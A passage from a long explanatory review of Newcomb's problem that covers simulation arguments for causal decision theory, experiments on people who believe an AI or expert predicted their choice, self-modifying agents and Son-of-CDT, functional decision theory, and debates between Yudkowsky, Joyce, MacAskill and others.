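Theodora would behave exactly this way if, on each occasion, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. There would then be six simulations and one real Dorothea. If Dorothea reasons as a thirder, she should assign probability 6/7 to being one of the simulations.

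The results depend on the shape of F:

- If F is a polynomial of a certain kind, as in this example, a fixed number of simulations can reproduce it exactly. A thirder who follows CDT can then endorse any policy that was best in advance.
- If F is continuous (it has no jumps), a series of simulation models can come as close to it as one likes. CDT then permits policies in these models that come closer and closer to the best ones.
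- If F is differentiable (it has a definite slope everywhere), the agent can have suitable beliefs about where she is without any fixed simulation model, and CDT again permits every policy that was best in advance.

These theorems show that CDT permits the best policies, but they leave open whether it also permits others. When F jumps, there are problems in which no reasonable beliefs about being simulated will always make CDT compatible with the best policy. Nozick's original story contains such a jump, because the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who chooses at random. An agent certain to take one box would probably find the million, but she would lose it if she allowed even a tiny chance of taking both.

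It is less clear why Dorothea should believe that she may be a simulation, since no one in the story is simulating her. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that functions as she does, including a prediction in someone else's mind. That is plausible for an exact copy of her reasoning, but much less so for a sister who behaves somewhat like her.

The mathematics depends only on how the forecast varies with the agent's policy, not on how the predictor makes the forecast. A predictor that sorts people by height and brain volume could be right 75% of the time, and so could one that tosses a coin and sometimes runs a simulation. Neal treats these as different problems. With the first predictor, the agent should take both boxes, because it has never considered her reasons. With the second, she should take only one, because it may be considering her reasons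 now, in which case her decision can still affect the forecast.

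## Experiments with people who believe they have been predicted

To build his predictor, Neal would first have to persuade many people that it already existed. Psychologists have done this on a smaller scale with predictors they invented. Their experiments test whether believing in a predictor changes how people choose. Advocates of EDT and CDT could accept the same results and still disagree about what the participants should have done, so the experiments do not test whether it is rational to let that belief influence a choice.

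### A program that did not exist

In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) put Newcomb's problem to 40 people who had just answered several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas. The researchers told participants that a program from MIT had analysed each person's answers and predicted their choice in one last problem. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 points or nothing, depending on the prediction. The researchers also told them that 92% of people who took only Box B had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both boxes. Of the 40 participants, 65% took only Box B and 35% took both.

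On those figures, the expected value under EDT is 230 points for taking Box B alone and 62.5 for taking both boxes, so most participants chose as EDT recommends. But there was no program, and Neal doubts that this was a proper Newcomb problem. The stakes were only about a dollar, which gave participants little reason to question the program's record or to think for long. Ahmed suggests that participants thought the program detected their initial inclinations, in which case, by Eells's argument, even EDT would recommend taking both boxes. Neal sees little reason to think they understood it this way.

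Shafir and Tversky offered a different explanation, based on their prisoner's dilemma experiments. Some people defected when they knew the other player's choice, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it. They thought that uncertainty had stopped these people from working through each case, and that the same thing might happen in Newcomb's problem. They called one form of this "quasi-magical thinking", which means acting as if one's choice could influence something already settled, without believing that it can. The pattern doesn't establish their explanation, because an evidential decision theorist can also change her choice once she knows what the other player did, as Ahmed's reply to Pollock implies.

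All 40 participants faced the same supposed predictor, so the experiment can't show how many would have taken only Box B without one. Comparing it with other surveys doesn't help much, because answers to Newcomb's problem vary greatly with how it is presented. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* collects the earlier results. In 1974, 74% of 652 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* chose one box, as did 17 of 19 participants in a 1979 experiment by MacCrimmon and Larson. Bourget and Chalmers found that about 31% of philosophers favored one-boxing and 40% favored two-boxing.

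The same paper reports two new online studies that use a scenario set on a game show. The host offers the contestant $1,000. A machine that has never been wrong in two million predictions has already paid $1,000,000 into her bank account if it predicted that she would refuse. Refusing therefore corresponds to one-boxing. In the first study, 84 of 99 people refused, but in the second only 31 of 92 did.

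The researchers had changed three things between the studies. They added a sentence saying that the machine worked from information it collected before the show, they recruited from a different website, and they asked four comprehension questions about the problem instead of two. The original two questions covered only cases in which the machine was right. The researchers suspect that asking about the machine's possible mistakes mattered most, because it reminded people that the money was either already there or not. They can't be sure, since they made all three changes at once. They also excluded 71% of the people they recruited for each study, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks.

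They then asked participants to imagine waking the next morning, unable to remember what they had chosen. A causal decision theorist who takes the $1,000 should still hope to learn that she refused it, because people who refuse are nearly always rich. In the second study, however, 56 of the 61 people who took the $1,000 preferred to learn that they had taken it, so two-boxers do not necessarily reason as CDT's defenders do.

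### Giving up a certain dollar

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, added the comparison groups that Shafir and Tversky's experiment lacked. They ran four preregistered online studies with 1,305 participants. In the basic task, Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. They told participants that an AI system had already predicted their choice, that Box B held $3 only if the system had predicted they would take only Box B, and that nothing they did now could change the contents. They did not say how accurate the system was, and no algorithm actually made any predictions.

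In the comparison groups for the first two studies, participants believed that a random device had determined what was in Box B. Under both EDT and CDT, one-boxing then meant giving up a dollar for nothing.

| | Participants | One-boxing with AI prediction | One-boxing in comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 200 | 41.0% | 26.0% |
| Study 2, no interaction | 601 in both parts | 45.0% | 15.3% |
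| Study 2, interaction first | | 42.0% | 15.3% |
| Study 3, imagined situations | 303 | 26.7% | 10.6% |

In Study 1, participants saw either a robot whose eyes followed their cursor or a picture of a spinning wheel. In one part of Study 2, they first talked with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Naito and Shirado had instructed it to ask about purchases, luck and regret, to make participants feel understood, and to finish by saying that it knew what they would do next. The conversation had no detectable effect beyond that of simply mentioning an AI system.

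Combining the two studies, Naito and Shirado estimate that AI prediction multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.45 to 4.70. The odds are the share of people who one-box divided by the share who don't. This is good evidence that the story about prediction changed people's choices. But between 15% and 26% of participants one-boxed even when a random device filled the box, although they had passed a comprehension check. Some of the one-boxers in the AI groups would presumably have one-boxed without a predictor.

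Study 3 used three imagined situations, and no money depended on the answers. In one, a job candidate has finished her interviews with a company that makes an offer only if it predicts that she will not interview elsewhere. The company has already made its decision, and she must now accept or decline an interview with another company. Declining counts as one-boxing. The other situations concerned a coupon for mobile data and an application for freelance work. Participants one-boxed in 36.6% of choices when the predictor was a human expert, compared with 26.7% when it was an AI, so the effect does not depend on the predictor being an AI. Some participants said they distrusted AI or would rather have a person decide.

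These situations also give participants a reason to one-box that has nothing to do with evidence. The candidate learns that the company wants people who are not looking elsewhere, and she may decline the second interview to please it. The comparison version does not tell her this. Participants who think the decision is still to come also have a causal reason to behave well. For example, one participant applied for a single freelance task because the AI "will screen me out" if she tried for both, even though the description said the screening was over.

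### Predictive binding

Naito and Shirado propose that a prediction can tie together what a person expects to do and what she thinks the system has foreseen. They call this predictive binding, and it requires her to believe that the AI can predict the act she anticipates taking and to expect her actual choice to match that anticipation. If she believes both, she stops considering the outcomes in which the prediction is wrong. Both acts are still open to her, but she compares only two of the four possible payoffs, $3 for taking one box and $1 for taking both, so one-boxing looks better.

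A participant who accepts only the first part may think that the AI has foreseen what she was going to do, but that she can now do something else, and so take both boxes. This could explain a surprising result in Study 2. After choosing, but before seeing what was in Box B, participants estimated how often the predictor would match their choice in 100 attempts. The average was 62.1 in the AI group without a conversation and 62.9 in the group with one, while the comparison groups averaged close to 50. But within the AI groups, one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates, with no reliable difference between them.

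Naito and Shirado conclude that the second part of predictive binding, which they call internal coherence, explains the difference. They inferred coherence from people's choices rather than measuring it directly, using a statistical model in which participants reason partly causally and partly evidentially. Estimated coherence was 0.68 for the AI groups and 0.44 for the random groups, but the uncertainty was large. The estimated probability that coherence was higher with AI was 82.6%, which Naito and Shirado acknowledge is not decisive.

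The estimates of accuracy also make it doubtful that most one-boxers were calculating as EDT recommends. With these prizes,

V(one box) = 3R

V(both boxes) = 1 + 3(1 − R)

so one-boxing has the higher value only if R is above two thirds. At 62%, it is worth $1.86 and two-boxing is worth $2.14. Some participants must have given higher estimates than the average, but if people had been applying the formula, one-boxers should have given clearly higher estimates than two-boxers.

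Participants' written explanations suggest several kinds of reasoning. One wrote that she had to "suppress my desire for security and commit fully to Box B", which sounds like an evidential argument. Others expected the AI to predict that they would cautiously take both boxes, so they took only Box B. This was a mistake under any theory, because if the AI had predicted two-boxing, Box B was empty and they would leave with nothing. They seem to have treated the problem as a guessing game won by being unpredictable.

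One-boxers also reported a greater liking for risk, so some may have gambled on the larger prize. Others may have taken the cover story as a hint that the experimenters expected them to choose Box B, or that the $3 was probably there. The comparison groups do not rule this out, because a spinning wheel does not suggest that the experimenters expect a particular choice. Beliefs about free will and determinism were not associated with the choice.

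A single choice between boxes can't separate these explanations. A stronger test would give different groups different figures for the predictor's accuracy, some below two thirds and some above. One-boxing should become much more common above that threshold if participants are reasoning evidentially, but the exact figure should matter less if they are following a habit or responding to a hint.

### The same forecast five times

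In Study 4, 201 participants played five rounds and saw the prediction and the result after each one. The AI always predicted one-boxing for 100 of them and two-boxing for the other 101, and the participants were not told this.

When the AI kept predicting two-boxing, the share of one-boxers fell from about half to 30.6%, so the prediction was right about 69% of the time in the last round. In the other group, about half still one-boxed at the end. Accuracy over both groups rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the predictions never changed.

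Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. In one sense it was, since the prediction of two-boxing left the box empty, which led people to two-box. But they would probably have learned to take the dollar if the other box was always empty, even without believing that an AI had predicted them. The experiment had no comparison group to show how quickly that would happen. In the other group, one-boxers found $3 every time and never saw the AI make a mistake, so they had little reason to change.

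Even people for whom the AI always predicted two-boxing were still twice as likely to one-box in the last round as people who faced the random device in Study 2. Naito and Shirado take this as a sign that the AI's influence survives repeated failure, though the comparison is not exact, because people in Study 2 chose only once. Participants' average estimate of the AI's accuracy stayed close to 57.6%. Naito and Shirado's regression implies, however, that the estimate rose by about one point per round in the group where accuracy was improving and fell by slightly more than one point per round in the other, so people were slowly learning something about the predictor.

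### What the lost earnings show

Naito and Shirado calculate that one-boxing reduced participants' earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%. The lower figure assumes that the AI always predicts one-boxing, so a one-boxer gets $3 instead of $4. The higher figure assumes that it always predicts two-boxing, so she gets nothing instead of $1. Both figures are averages over all participants in the AI groups of the first two studies, about 43% of whom one-boxed.

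Both calculations hold the contents of Box B fixed while the choice varies, as CDT does. This is the right way to calculate what these participants lost, because the predictions had no connection with them. With a predictor that was actually 80% accurate, one-boxers would average $2.40 and two-boxers $1.60. The participants did not know which kind of predictor they faced. Their losses show the cost of trusting a predictor with no skill, which defenders of one-boxing do not recommend.

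Naito and Shirado therefore do not call one-boxing irrational, and they note that evidential reasoning can justify it. Even if the predictor had been skilled and one-boxers had earned more money, that would not have settled whether one-boxing is rational, as Neal's example of the two groups shows.

### Acting to produce a good sign

People may also choose an act for what it indicates when nobody claims to have predicted them. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. They presented the study as research on the psychological and medical aspects of athletics, as *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023) recounts. After the first immersion, they told one group that people with the healthier of two heart types can tolerate cold water for longer after exercise, and told the other group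 that these people tolerate it for less time.

According to the Stanford University News Service, most participants' tolerance changed in the direction they believed indicated better health. Exercise alone can't explain this, because it would have affected both groups in the same way. Most participants also denied consciously trying to change their tolerance.

The problem has the same structure as the smoking lesion case, and the tickle defence applies here too. If a participant notices that she is forcing herself to keep her arm in the water because she wants a good result, the result is stronger evidence of what she wants than of how healthy her heart is. Participants could be reassured by a good result only if they overlooked their effort to produce it.

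Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, later proposed that this kind of self-deception needs some imprecision in the situation, which lets people treat their deliberate actions as something they merely observe about themselves. They tested the idea in four experiments with a dot-tracking task. *Effort denial in self-deception* describes an experiment closer to the original experiment, in which women changed how much pain they tolerated when they thought it was a sign of how good their skin would be in future, while their reports of how hard they had tried changed in the opposite direction. A second experiment in the paper found the same pattern in a search task that participants took to be a sign of self-control.

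A one-boxer does not have to deceive herself in this way. She can admit that she is taking one box because it would be good news, and a reliable predictor will have foreseen that too. The cold-water results therefore show that people are drawn to acts that look like good signs, but these results are weak evidence that people facing Newcomb's problem reason as EDT says they should.

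## Changing oneself before the prediction is made

The people in these experiments believed that the prediction had already been made, so all they could do was choose. Someone who hears about the boxes before the prediction can also change how she will choose. Suppose that an agent who follows CDT can alter her own way of deciding, and learns on Monday that a predictor will examine her on Tuesday, fill the boxes on Wednesday and let her choose on Friday. She might be a program with access to its own code, or a person who can't break her resolutions. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines people evolving this inability to break resolutions in a world so full of chocolate-chip cookies that they need it to stick to their diets.

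### What the change is worth

On Monday she compares two acts. She can leave CDT in place, or she can replace it with a rule that agrees with CDT everywhere except in Newcomb's problem, where it takes one box. Her decision will affect what the predictor finds on Tuesday, and so what goes into the opaque box. If R is 0.9, the causal values are

EU(change) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

EU(no change) = 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000

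CDT therefore recommends that she pay up to $799,000 to stop following CDT and become a one-boxer. EDT gives the same two figures for the acts themselves on Friday, but a causal decision theorist can accept them on Monday because changing herself then helps to cause the forecast. Even if she saw only a 1% chance of ever meeting the predictor, the change would be worth $7,990.

She could still refuse to change if she valued her present way of thinking for its own sake. Yudkowsky recalls Isaac Asimov's remark that he would take only the transparent box, and imagines an agent so proud of her clear thinking that no bribe could make her give it up. Such an agent would be content with CDT, but only because she valued keeping it so highly.

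The change is also useless if nobody can detect it. Yudkowsky borrows a game from McClennen, the advocate of resolute choice. Row moves first and Column second, and each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's:

| | Column cooperates | Column takes advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts Column | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays safe | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column gets 1 more by taking advantage than by cooperating, whatever Row has done. Row foresees this and plays safe, so each of them gets 2. Column would do better, with 2.8, if he spent 0.2 on a device that visibly forced him to cooperate. But if he only resolves to cooperate and Row can't tell, Row plays safe and Column gets 1, his worst result. A private resolution is more useful to the agent in Newcomb's problem, because her predictor can detect it as well as it detects anything else about her.

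EDT has a similar difficulty with a problem Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda. Researchers give you one of two sodas at random. The first produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the second for vanilla, and you can't tell which you have drunk. Everyone who drinks the first soda later receives $1,000,000, and anyone who eats the vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. In the past, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda. When the ice cream arrives, EDT assigns a value of $900,000 to chocolate and $101,000 to vanilla. Before the soda arrives, a commitment to either flavour is no evidence about which soda you will get, so EDT assigns $501,000 to committing to vanilla and $500,000 to committing to chocolate. An evidential decision theorist would therefore pay to commit herself to vanilla, but would eat chocolate without the commitment.

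Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's Problem. Three took one box, and all four chose vanilla. He admits that this is a small sample, but the three who took one box made the choices they would have committed themselves to in advance. Neither CDT nor EDT recommends both of those choices when the time comes to choose. Their answers also suggest that people can one-box without using EDT's reasoning.

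### Where the new rule stops

A causal agent who can rewrite herself will make her later self take one box only from predictors that scan her after the rewriting. Suppose she gains this power at 7 a.m. and at 9 a.m. meets two predictors, each with its own pair of boxes. One scanned her brain at 8 a.m. and the other at 6 a.m. At seven, she wants her later self to take one box from the predictor that scans her at eight, because the rewriting will affect what it finds. She wants her later self to take both boxes from the other predictor, because nothing she does at seven can affect a scan made at six. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* calls the rule she would adopt "Son-of-CDT".

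The two predictors may be equally accurate. The one that scanned her at six can foresee how she will rewrite herself at seven. If each has an R of 0.9, she can expect $900,000 from the first and $101,000 from the second.

Critics of CDT find the cut-off at seven o'clock arbitrary, because that time matters only as the moment she became able to change. At nine, the two problems look the same to her, and people who would take one box do equally well in both. Arbital compares the rule to a principle of good reasoning under which you follow the evidence about everything except what Fred from accounting says.

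Defenders of CDT reply that the cut-off isn't arbitrary, because it separates what she could still affect from what she couldn't. A vaccine likewise has to come before the infection. They judge a change she makes in herself by what it will cause, as they judge any other act, so they expect its date to matter. The critics judge a rule by how well people who have it do, and the date makes no difference to that.

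Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, discuss a related case in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. CDT recommends defection, as it does to psychological twins. Soares and Fallenstein, who are critics of CDT, agree with this advice for an outsider who can reprogram one of the two after the copying, since the other's behavior will not change. They disagree with it for a programmer who is writing the agent before anyone copies it. A self-modifying agent falls between these cases. By causal standards it resembles the outsider, but if it rewrites itself to defect, its copy will reason the same way and defect too.

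Arbital also argues that CDT is dynamically inconsistent. Before the predictor comes, a causal agent might pay an assistant $100 to stand by and shoot her unless she leaves the $1,000 behind. If she unexpectedly got a chance to send him away after the predictor had filled the boxes, she would pay another $100 to do so.

Yudkowsky fairly presents the causal decision theorist's answer, which is that she prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 at both times, so her preferences haven't reversed. She can reasonably treat an early commitment differently from a late decision because only the early commitment helps to fill the box. Yudkowsky instead calls a problem time-invariant if people who take the same act get the same result no matter when they decided on it. Newcomb's problem meets this definition because the predictor is as accurate about people who decide on the spot as about people who committed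 long before. Someone who at seven wants to take one box and at nine wants to take both is then inconsistent. But a causal decision theorist has no reason to accept a definition that ignores what each decision causes, and Yudkowsky concedes that the definition needs a separate defence.

### Keeping the option of switching

An agent could seemingly do even better by looking like a one-boxer on Tuesday and taking both boxes on Friday, which would earn her $1,001,000. She would sincerely lean towards one box while the predictor examined her, but keep the option of changing her mind and use it once the money was in place.

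Switching to two-boxing at the last minute is also a policy, and the predictor can detect it. Suppose a thousand people follow it. If the predictor forecast one-boxing for all of them, it would be wrong a thousand times. A predictor with an R of 0.9 must forecast two-boxing for about 900 of them, so about 900 find $1,000 and the other hundred find $1,001,000. The average is $101,000, the same as for people who never pretended to be one-boxers. Switching at the last minute would help only someone who was harder to predict than everyone else.

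Yudkowsky excludes such manoeuvres by defining an agent's "decision-type" as what she actually ends up doing, not any resolution she makes on the way. He had in mind a rabbi he once knew, who avoided a red light by driving through a petrol station on the corner. The rabbi considered this acceptable as long as he meant to buy petrol when he turned in and only then changed his mind. Newcomb's predictor would forecast the route he finally took, regardless of what he intended when he turned in.

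She doesn't have to get rid of the option to take both boxes. The predictor leaves the box empty because it expects her to take both, and someone who could take both, thinks about it and takes one will usually find the million. She could reconsider as often as she liked if she reliably decided to take one box, whereas the agent's best hope in the toxin puzzle was to avoid reconsidering. But an agent who expects to follow CDT on Friday knows that she will take both boxes if she can, so she has to remove that option or change her decision rule.

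### Which problems are a fair test

The causal agent on Monday lacks reflective consistency, since she would pay to replace her way of deciding. But Yudkowsky doesn't conclude from this alone that CDT is irrational, because every sensible theory would fail the test of reflective consistency as it stands.

He shows this with the Alphabetical Box, a harsher version of the predictor that pays people for following the alphabet. A superintelligence offers a parent two boxes, A with $1,000 and B with $2,000. It can observe her thoughts, and it will kill her daughter unless she picks a box purely because its label comes first in the alphabet. Taking box A in order to save her daughter doesn't count. A parent who can rewrite her own code should adopt the alphabetical rule for that one choice, and nobody would say that her doing so exposed a flaw in considering consequences.

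Yudkowsky therefore restricts the test to "decision-determined" problems, in which no step in the mechanism that produces the outcome depends on anything about the agent except her decision-type. In Newcomb's problem, two steps depend on her decision-type, the predictor's filling of the box and her collecting, and neither depends on her reasons, genes or age. The Alphabetical Box fails the test because the superintelligence responds to how she chooses. Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem also fails, because its rule against choosing at random applies even to people who take one box because of a coin flip.

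He bases the test on the mechanism because past results can mislead. Suppose vaccine A makes everyone ill for a week, while vaccine B makes people with one genotype ill for a month and people with another ill for a day. If, by coincidence, only people with the first genotype have tried B, it will seem from the records that B always causes a month's illness. Someone who knows she has the second genotype should still take B.

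The restriction may exclude more than Yudkowsky intended. The predictor Neal described sorts people by things like birthplace and brain volume rather than by their decisions. Under the restriction, a two-boxer's low earnings against such a predictor are no evidence that she chose badly. The argument from reflective consistency therefore applies only to predictors that respond to the decision itself.

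For decision-determined problems, Yudkowsky invents an agent named Gloria. She works out what each decision-type can expect to receive and makes the decision whose type can expect the most. In Newcomb's problem, she takes one box. No one can do better than Gloria on these problems if she knows how they work, and she never needs to commit herself in advance.

Yudkowsky calls the class of problems that suits CDT "action-determined". In these problems the outcome depends only on acts that the agent has already performed, and nobody can do better than a causal agent. Each theory therefore does as well as possible on its own class of problems, but Yudkowsky prefers the wider class, partly because of a story about Randy, who can press a brown button for $1,000 or an orange one for $10,000. The orange button will also cancel a payment of $1,000,000 on Wednesday. If Randy knows this but leaves it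 out of his calculation, he will press the orange button and lose the $1,000,000. Yudkowsky thinks that causal agents make the same mistake when they know that their decision-type settles what is in the box but leave this fact out. A causal theorist will accept the point about Randy, because pressing the button causes the loss, but deny that taking two boxes causes a similar loss.

Yudkowsky also claims that a causal agent who thought far enough ahead would resolve to always choose as Gloria would. This is true only if none of the predictions the agent will face has been made yet. If a predictor has already examined the agent, the agent becomes Son-of-CDT instead and still takes both of that predictor's boxes. Arbital's later account of the 7 a.m. cut-off corrects Yudkowsky's claim.

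A theory can be consistent without being right. "Always choose the first option in the alphabet" passes the consistency test because no rival theory comes before "alphabetical". FDT can also be treated unfairly. Arbital describes a predictor that bombed an orphanage two days ago if and only if FDT's procedure would pick up a certain $20 note in the street. The bombing didn't depend on what causal agents would do. They pick up the note and see nothing unfair, since by their standards anyone could have done the same.

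### How FDT reaches a decision

Gloria is defined only for problems that she fully understands and that depend on nothing but decisions. FDT is meant to give her answers in those problems and to work in others too. Arbital presents it as one of a family of "logical decision theories". FDT's formula picks out the policy π with the highest value of

Σ U(o) × P(o, if Q returns π)

Here Q is the whole calculation that the agent is now running, o runs over the possible outcomes, and U measures how much she wants each. The probability is the distinctive part. It is the probability that o would come about if, as a matter of logic, Q had π as its output. In practice, the agent proceeds as follows:

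1. She looks for every place in the problem where someone or something runs or models her procedure. In Newcomb's problem, there are two, the predictor's model of her and her own choice in front of the boxes.
2. She supposes that the procedure returns a certain policy, such as taking one box, and changes both places to match.
3. She leaves alone whatever doesn't depend on the procedure and works out how likely each outcome would then be.
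4. She repeats this for the other policies and compares the expected values.
5. She adopts the best policy and does what it prescribes for the situation she sees.

In Newcomb's problem, this gives the same figures as EDT, but the third step can lead the two theories to different recommendations. Arbital uses a variant of the smoking lesion case in which people catch an infection from cats that makes them fonder of cats. A vet has certified that the cat in front of you is healthy, but people who pet it are 10% more likely to have the infection already. EDT recommends leaving the cat alone. Whether you are infected doesn't depend on the output of your decision procedure, so FDT holds the probability of infection fixed and you may pet the cat. According to Arbital, the case is hard to set up properly, because if everyone followed FDT, everyone would pet the cat and petting would no longer be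 evidence of infection.

An ordinary commitment by a causal agent can affect only what happens after she makes it. She has to know roughly what she will face, and she has to give up an option or hand control of it to someone else. She may also have to pay. An agent who follows FDT can first hear of Newcomb's problem after the predictor has filled the opaque box or left it empty, and take only that box without having promised or paid anything. She keeps both options until she chooses. The predictor expected her to reason this way whenever she faced the problem, so it has probably put the million in the opaque box.

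### Policy and act in a causal graph

Spohn's graphs, in the discussion of the toxin puzzle, had a separate point for the agent's decision situation. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, make a similar move with the policy. In a mechanised causal graph, every ordinary variable has a partner that represents the rule by which it gets its value. The partner of an act is the agent's policy, and the partner of a prediction is the predictor's method. Newcomb's problem then has two routes from the policy to the money:

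policy → act → money

policy → predictor's method → prediction → money

The three theories put their question to this graph in different ways.

- CDT calculates E[U | do(act)]. The "do" means that one sets the act from outside, which deletes the arrow leading into it from the policy. The act then reveals nothing about the policy or the prediction, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.
- EDT calculates E[U | act]. No arrow is missing, so learning the act tells her about the policy, and the policy tells her about the prediction. This makes one box look better.
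- FDT calculates E[U | do(policy)]. She sets the policy from outside, and the effects run down both routes, to the act and to the prediction. Again one box is better.

One can also give CDT the policy to work with instead of the act. MacDermott and colleagues call this updateless CDT, and it is in effect the theory of someone who always does what she would have committed herself to. Comparing it with FDT shows what FDT adds to the idea of commitment:

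| | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | two boxes | defect |
| EDT | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | cooperate |

The twins in this version run the same source code. On a physical reading of causation, each twin has a separate policy compiled from that code, and changing one policy doesn't change the other, so even an agent who chooses policies will defect. FDT needs a logical reading of causation, on which changing the policy means changing what the code produces wherever it runs. There is then a causal arrow from one twin's policy to the other's. FDT doesn't need this reading in Newcomb's problem, because choosing a policy is enough there.

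The graph makes the dispute about Newcomb's problem easier to locate but can't resolve it, because it includes the agent's policy without showing when she can set it. The policy that affected the prediction is the one she had on Tuesday, and a traditional causal theorist will say that on Friday she can set only her act. By letting her set the policy, MacDermott and colleagues assume that she still has on Friday the power everyone agrees she had on Monday.

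### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Advocates of one-boxing think the one-boxer should be called rational because of her results. David Lewis answered their taunt that two-boxers end up poorer by saying that two-boxers can't help it if someone has chosen to reward irrationality. Gibbard and Harper, whom Yudkowsky quotes, had concluded from the problem in 1978 that a good enough predictor can make irrationality profitable without making it rational.

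Yudkowsky replies that this misdescribes the predictor. He imagines one that hates a certain kind of agent and leaves the box empty for her whatever she is going to do. Everyone should take both boxes in that case, and her poverty would not be evidence about her judgement. Newcomb's predictor instead fills the box for anyone it expects to take only that box, including someone who chooses by alphabetical order. Lewis could accept this and keep his main point, because he cares whether the agent can still affect the reward when she chooses, and the predictor's motives don't change that.

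James Joyce developed this answer in a dialogue that both Yudkowsky and Arbital quote. Rachel and Irene are each offered $1,000, and a psychologist has already paid $1,000,000 to whichever of them he expected to refuse it. Irene refuses and has the $1,000,000, while Rachel takes the $1,000 and gets nothing more. Irene asks Rachel whether she wishes she were more like her. Rachel says that of course she does, but only in the sense that she wishes she had had Irene's options. She argues that because she is the type who takes the money, $1,000 was the most she could get, and it would have been silly to turn it down.

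Yudkowsky thinks this concedes too much. He argues that Rachel only wishes she were someone who would refuse, not that she had Irene's genes or upbringing, and she can refuse. Arbital adds that Rachel is settling which type she is even as she declares it too late to change. Joyce can reply by distinguishing what Rachel's choice reveals or settles about her type from what it does to her bank account. By refusing, Rachel can make it true that she was a refuser all along. But unless her choice also explains the payment, she will then be a refuser whom the psychologist misjudged, and she will be $1,000 poorer.

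Someone who agrees with Lewis still has to account for Monday, when CDT recommends that the agent become irrational by CDT's own standard. Parfit holds that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, and the parent in the Alphabetical Box is a clear example, which Yudkowsky accepts. The two sides therefore agree that a good theory may sometimes recommend its own replacement, but disagree about whether Newcomb's problem is such a case. The test of reflective consistency can't settle this without the restriction to fair problems, and a causal theorist will define fairness in terms of acts instead of decision-types.

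Schwarz, who has also criticised FDT, rejects success as the right standard for a choice. He holds that if an agent's choice can no longer bring about an advantage, that advantage is irrelevant to the choice, however well people with another disposition have done. The philosopher William MacAskill, another critic of FDT, distinguishes the best procedure to have from the best act to perform, and points out that evidence about which procedure is best need not settle which act is best. Yudkowsky answers that the aim in Newcomb's problem is to leave with the most money, and that someone who forgets this has come to value defensible reasoning over results.

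It helps to say exactly what success means. Sjölander complains that writers on both sides declare one theory better than another without naming a measure, and he proposes one. Imagine that a policy-maker could give everyone in a population the same decision theory. The best theory is the one under which people would then receive the most on average. Let Δ be the amount by which giving people CDT instead of EDT would raise the probability of a two-boxing forecast. If people understand their situation correctly and the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, CDT does better only when

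Δ < small prize / large prize

With the usual prizes, the threshold for Δ is 0.001. If the predictor bases its forecast on people's decision theories and is 90% accurate, Δ is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, and an EDT agent gets $799,000 more on average than a CDT agent, which is what the causal agent would have paid on Monday. If the predictor relies on brain volume and birthplace, which a new theory doesn't change, Δ is 0 and the CDT agent gets $1,000 more on average.

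The same threshold limits a claim of Yudkowsky's. He argues that CDT is the wrong way to calculate even if other people's treatment of us depends on our dispositions only to a degree of 0.0001. With Newcomb's prizes, a dependence that slight would be worth $100, so Gloria would also take both boxes. The dependence could still change her choice when she had to pick an exact amount, as in dividing a budget.

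Sjölander's measure shows how much reason the agent has to change on Monday. It compares the outcomes of assigning theories before the forecast, which is over by Friday. To argue that the $799,000 still gives the agent a reason on Friday, an advocate of FDT has to show that what is in the box still depends on the agent's choice in some sense that matters.

### What depends on a procedure

According to FDT, the contents depend on the output of a procedure that both she and the predictor use. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which procedure a physical system is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. It might be computing the negative of each sum, or it might be computing the same sums as ours in a country where a minus sign marks a positive number. Its circuits are the same on either description. If which procedure it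 is running depends on how people read the display, it is odd for that to determine what an agent ought to do.

MacDermott and colleagues raise a separate difficulty about the evidence FDT requires. To apply EDT, one can watch similar people choose and record how they fare. To apply CDT, one can in principle assign acts at random, as in a medical trial, as long as the predictor can't foresee the assignment. For updateless CDT, one could assign policies at random. But an agent who follows FDT needs to know what would happen if a piece of source code had a different logical output everywhere at once. Nobody can run a trial of this, and no theory yet explains how to infer the result from other observations.

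Arbital first replies that every decision theory involves considering things that won't happen. We can't observe a world in which the agent takes the other option, because no such world exists. CDT and FDT have different rules for imagining one, and a causal theorist can't call FDT's answers false merely because they differ from her own.

Arbital then makes the same complaint against CDT. Suppose that two thirds of people take one box, and that a causal agent starts with a probability of 2/3 that the opaque box is full. She values taking both boxes at about $667,667, takes them, and usually finds $1,000. She has overestimated the option she took, which is the only one whose result anyone can check. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the ranking of her options doesn't depend on that probability, and she can lower it as she comes to expect to take both boxes.

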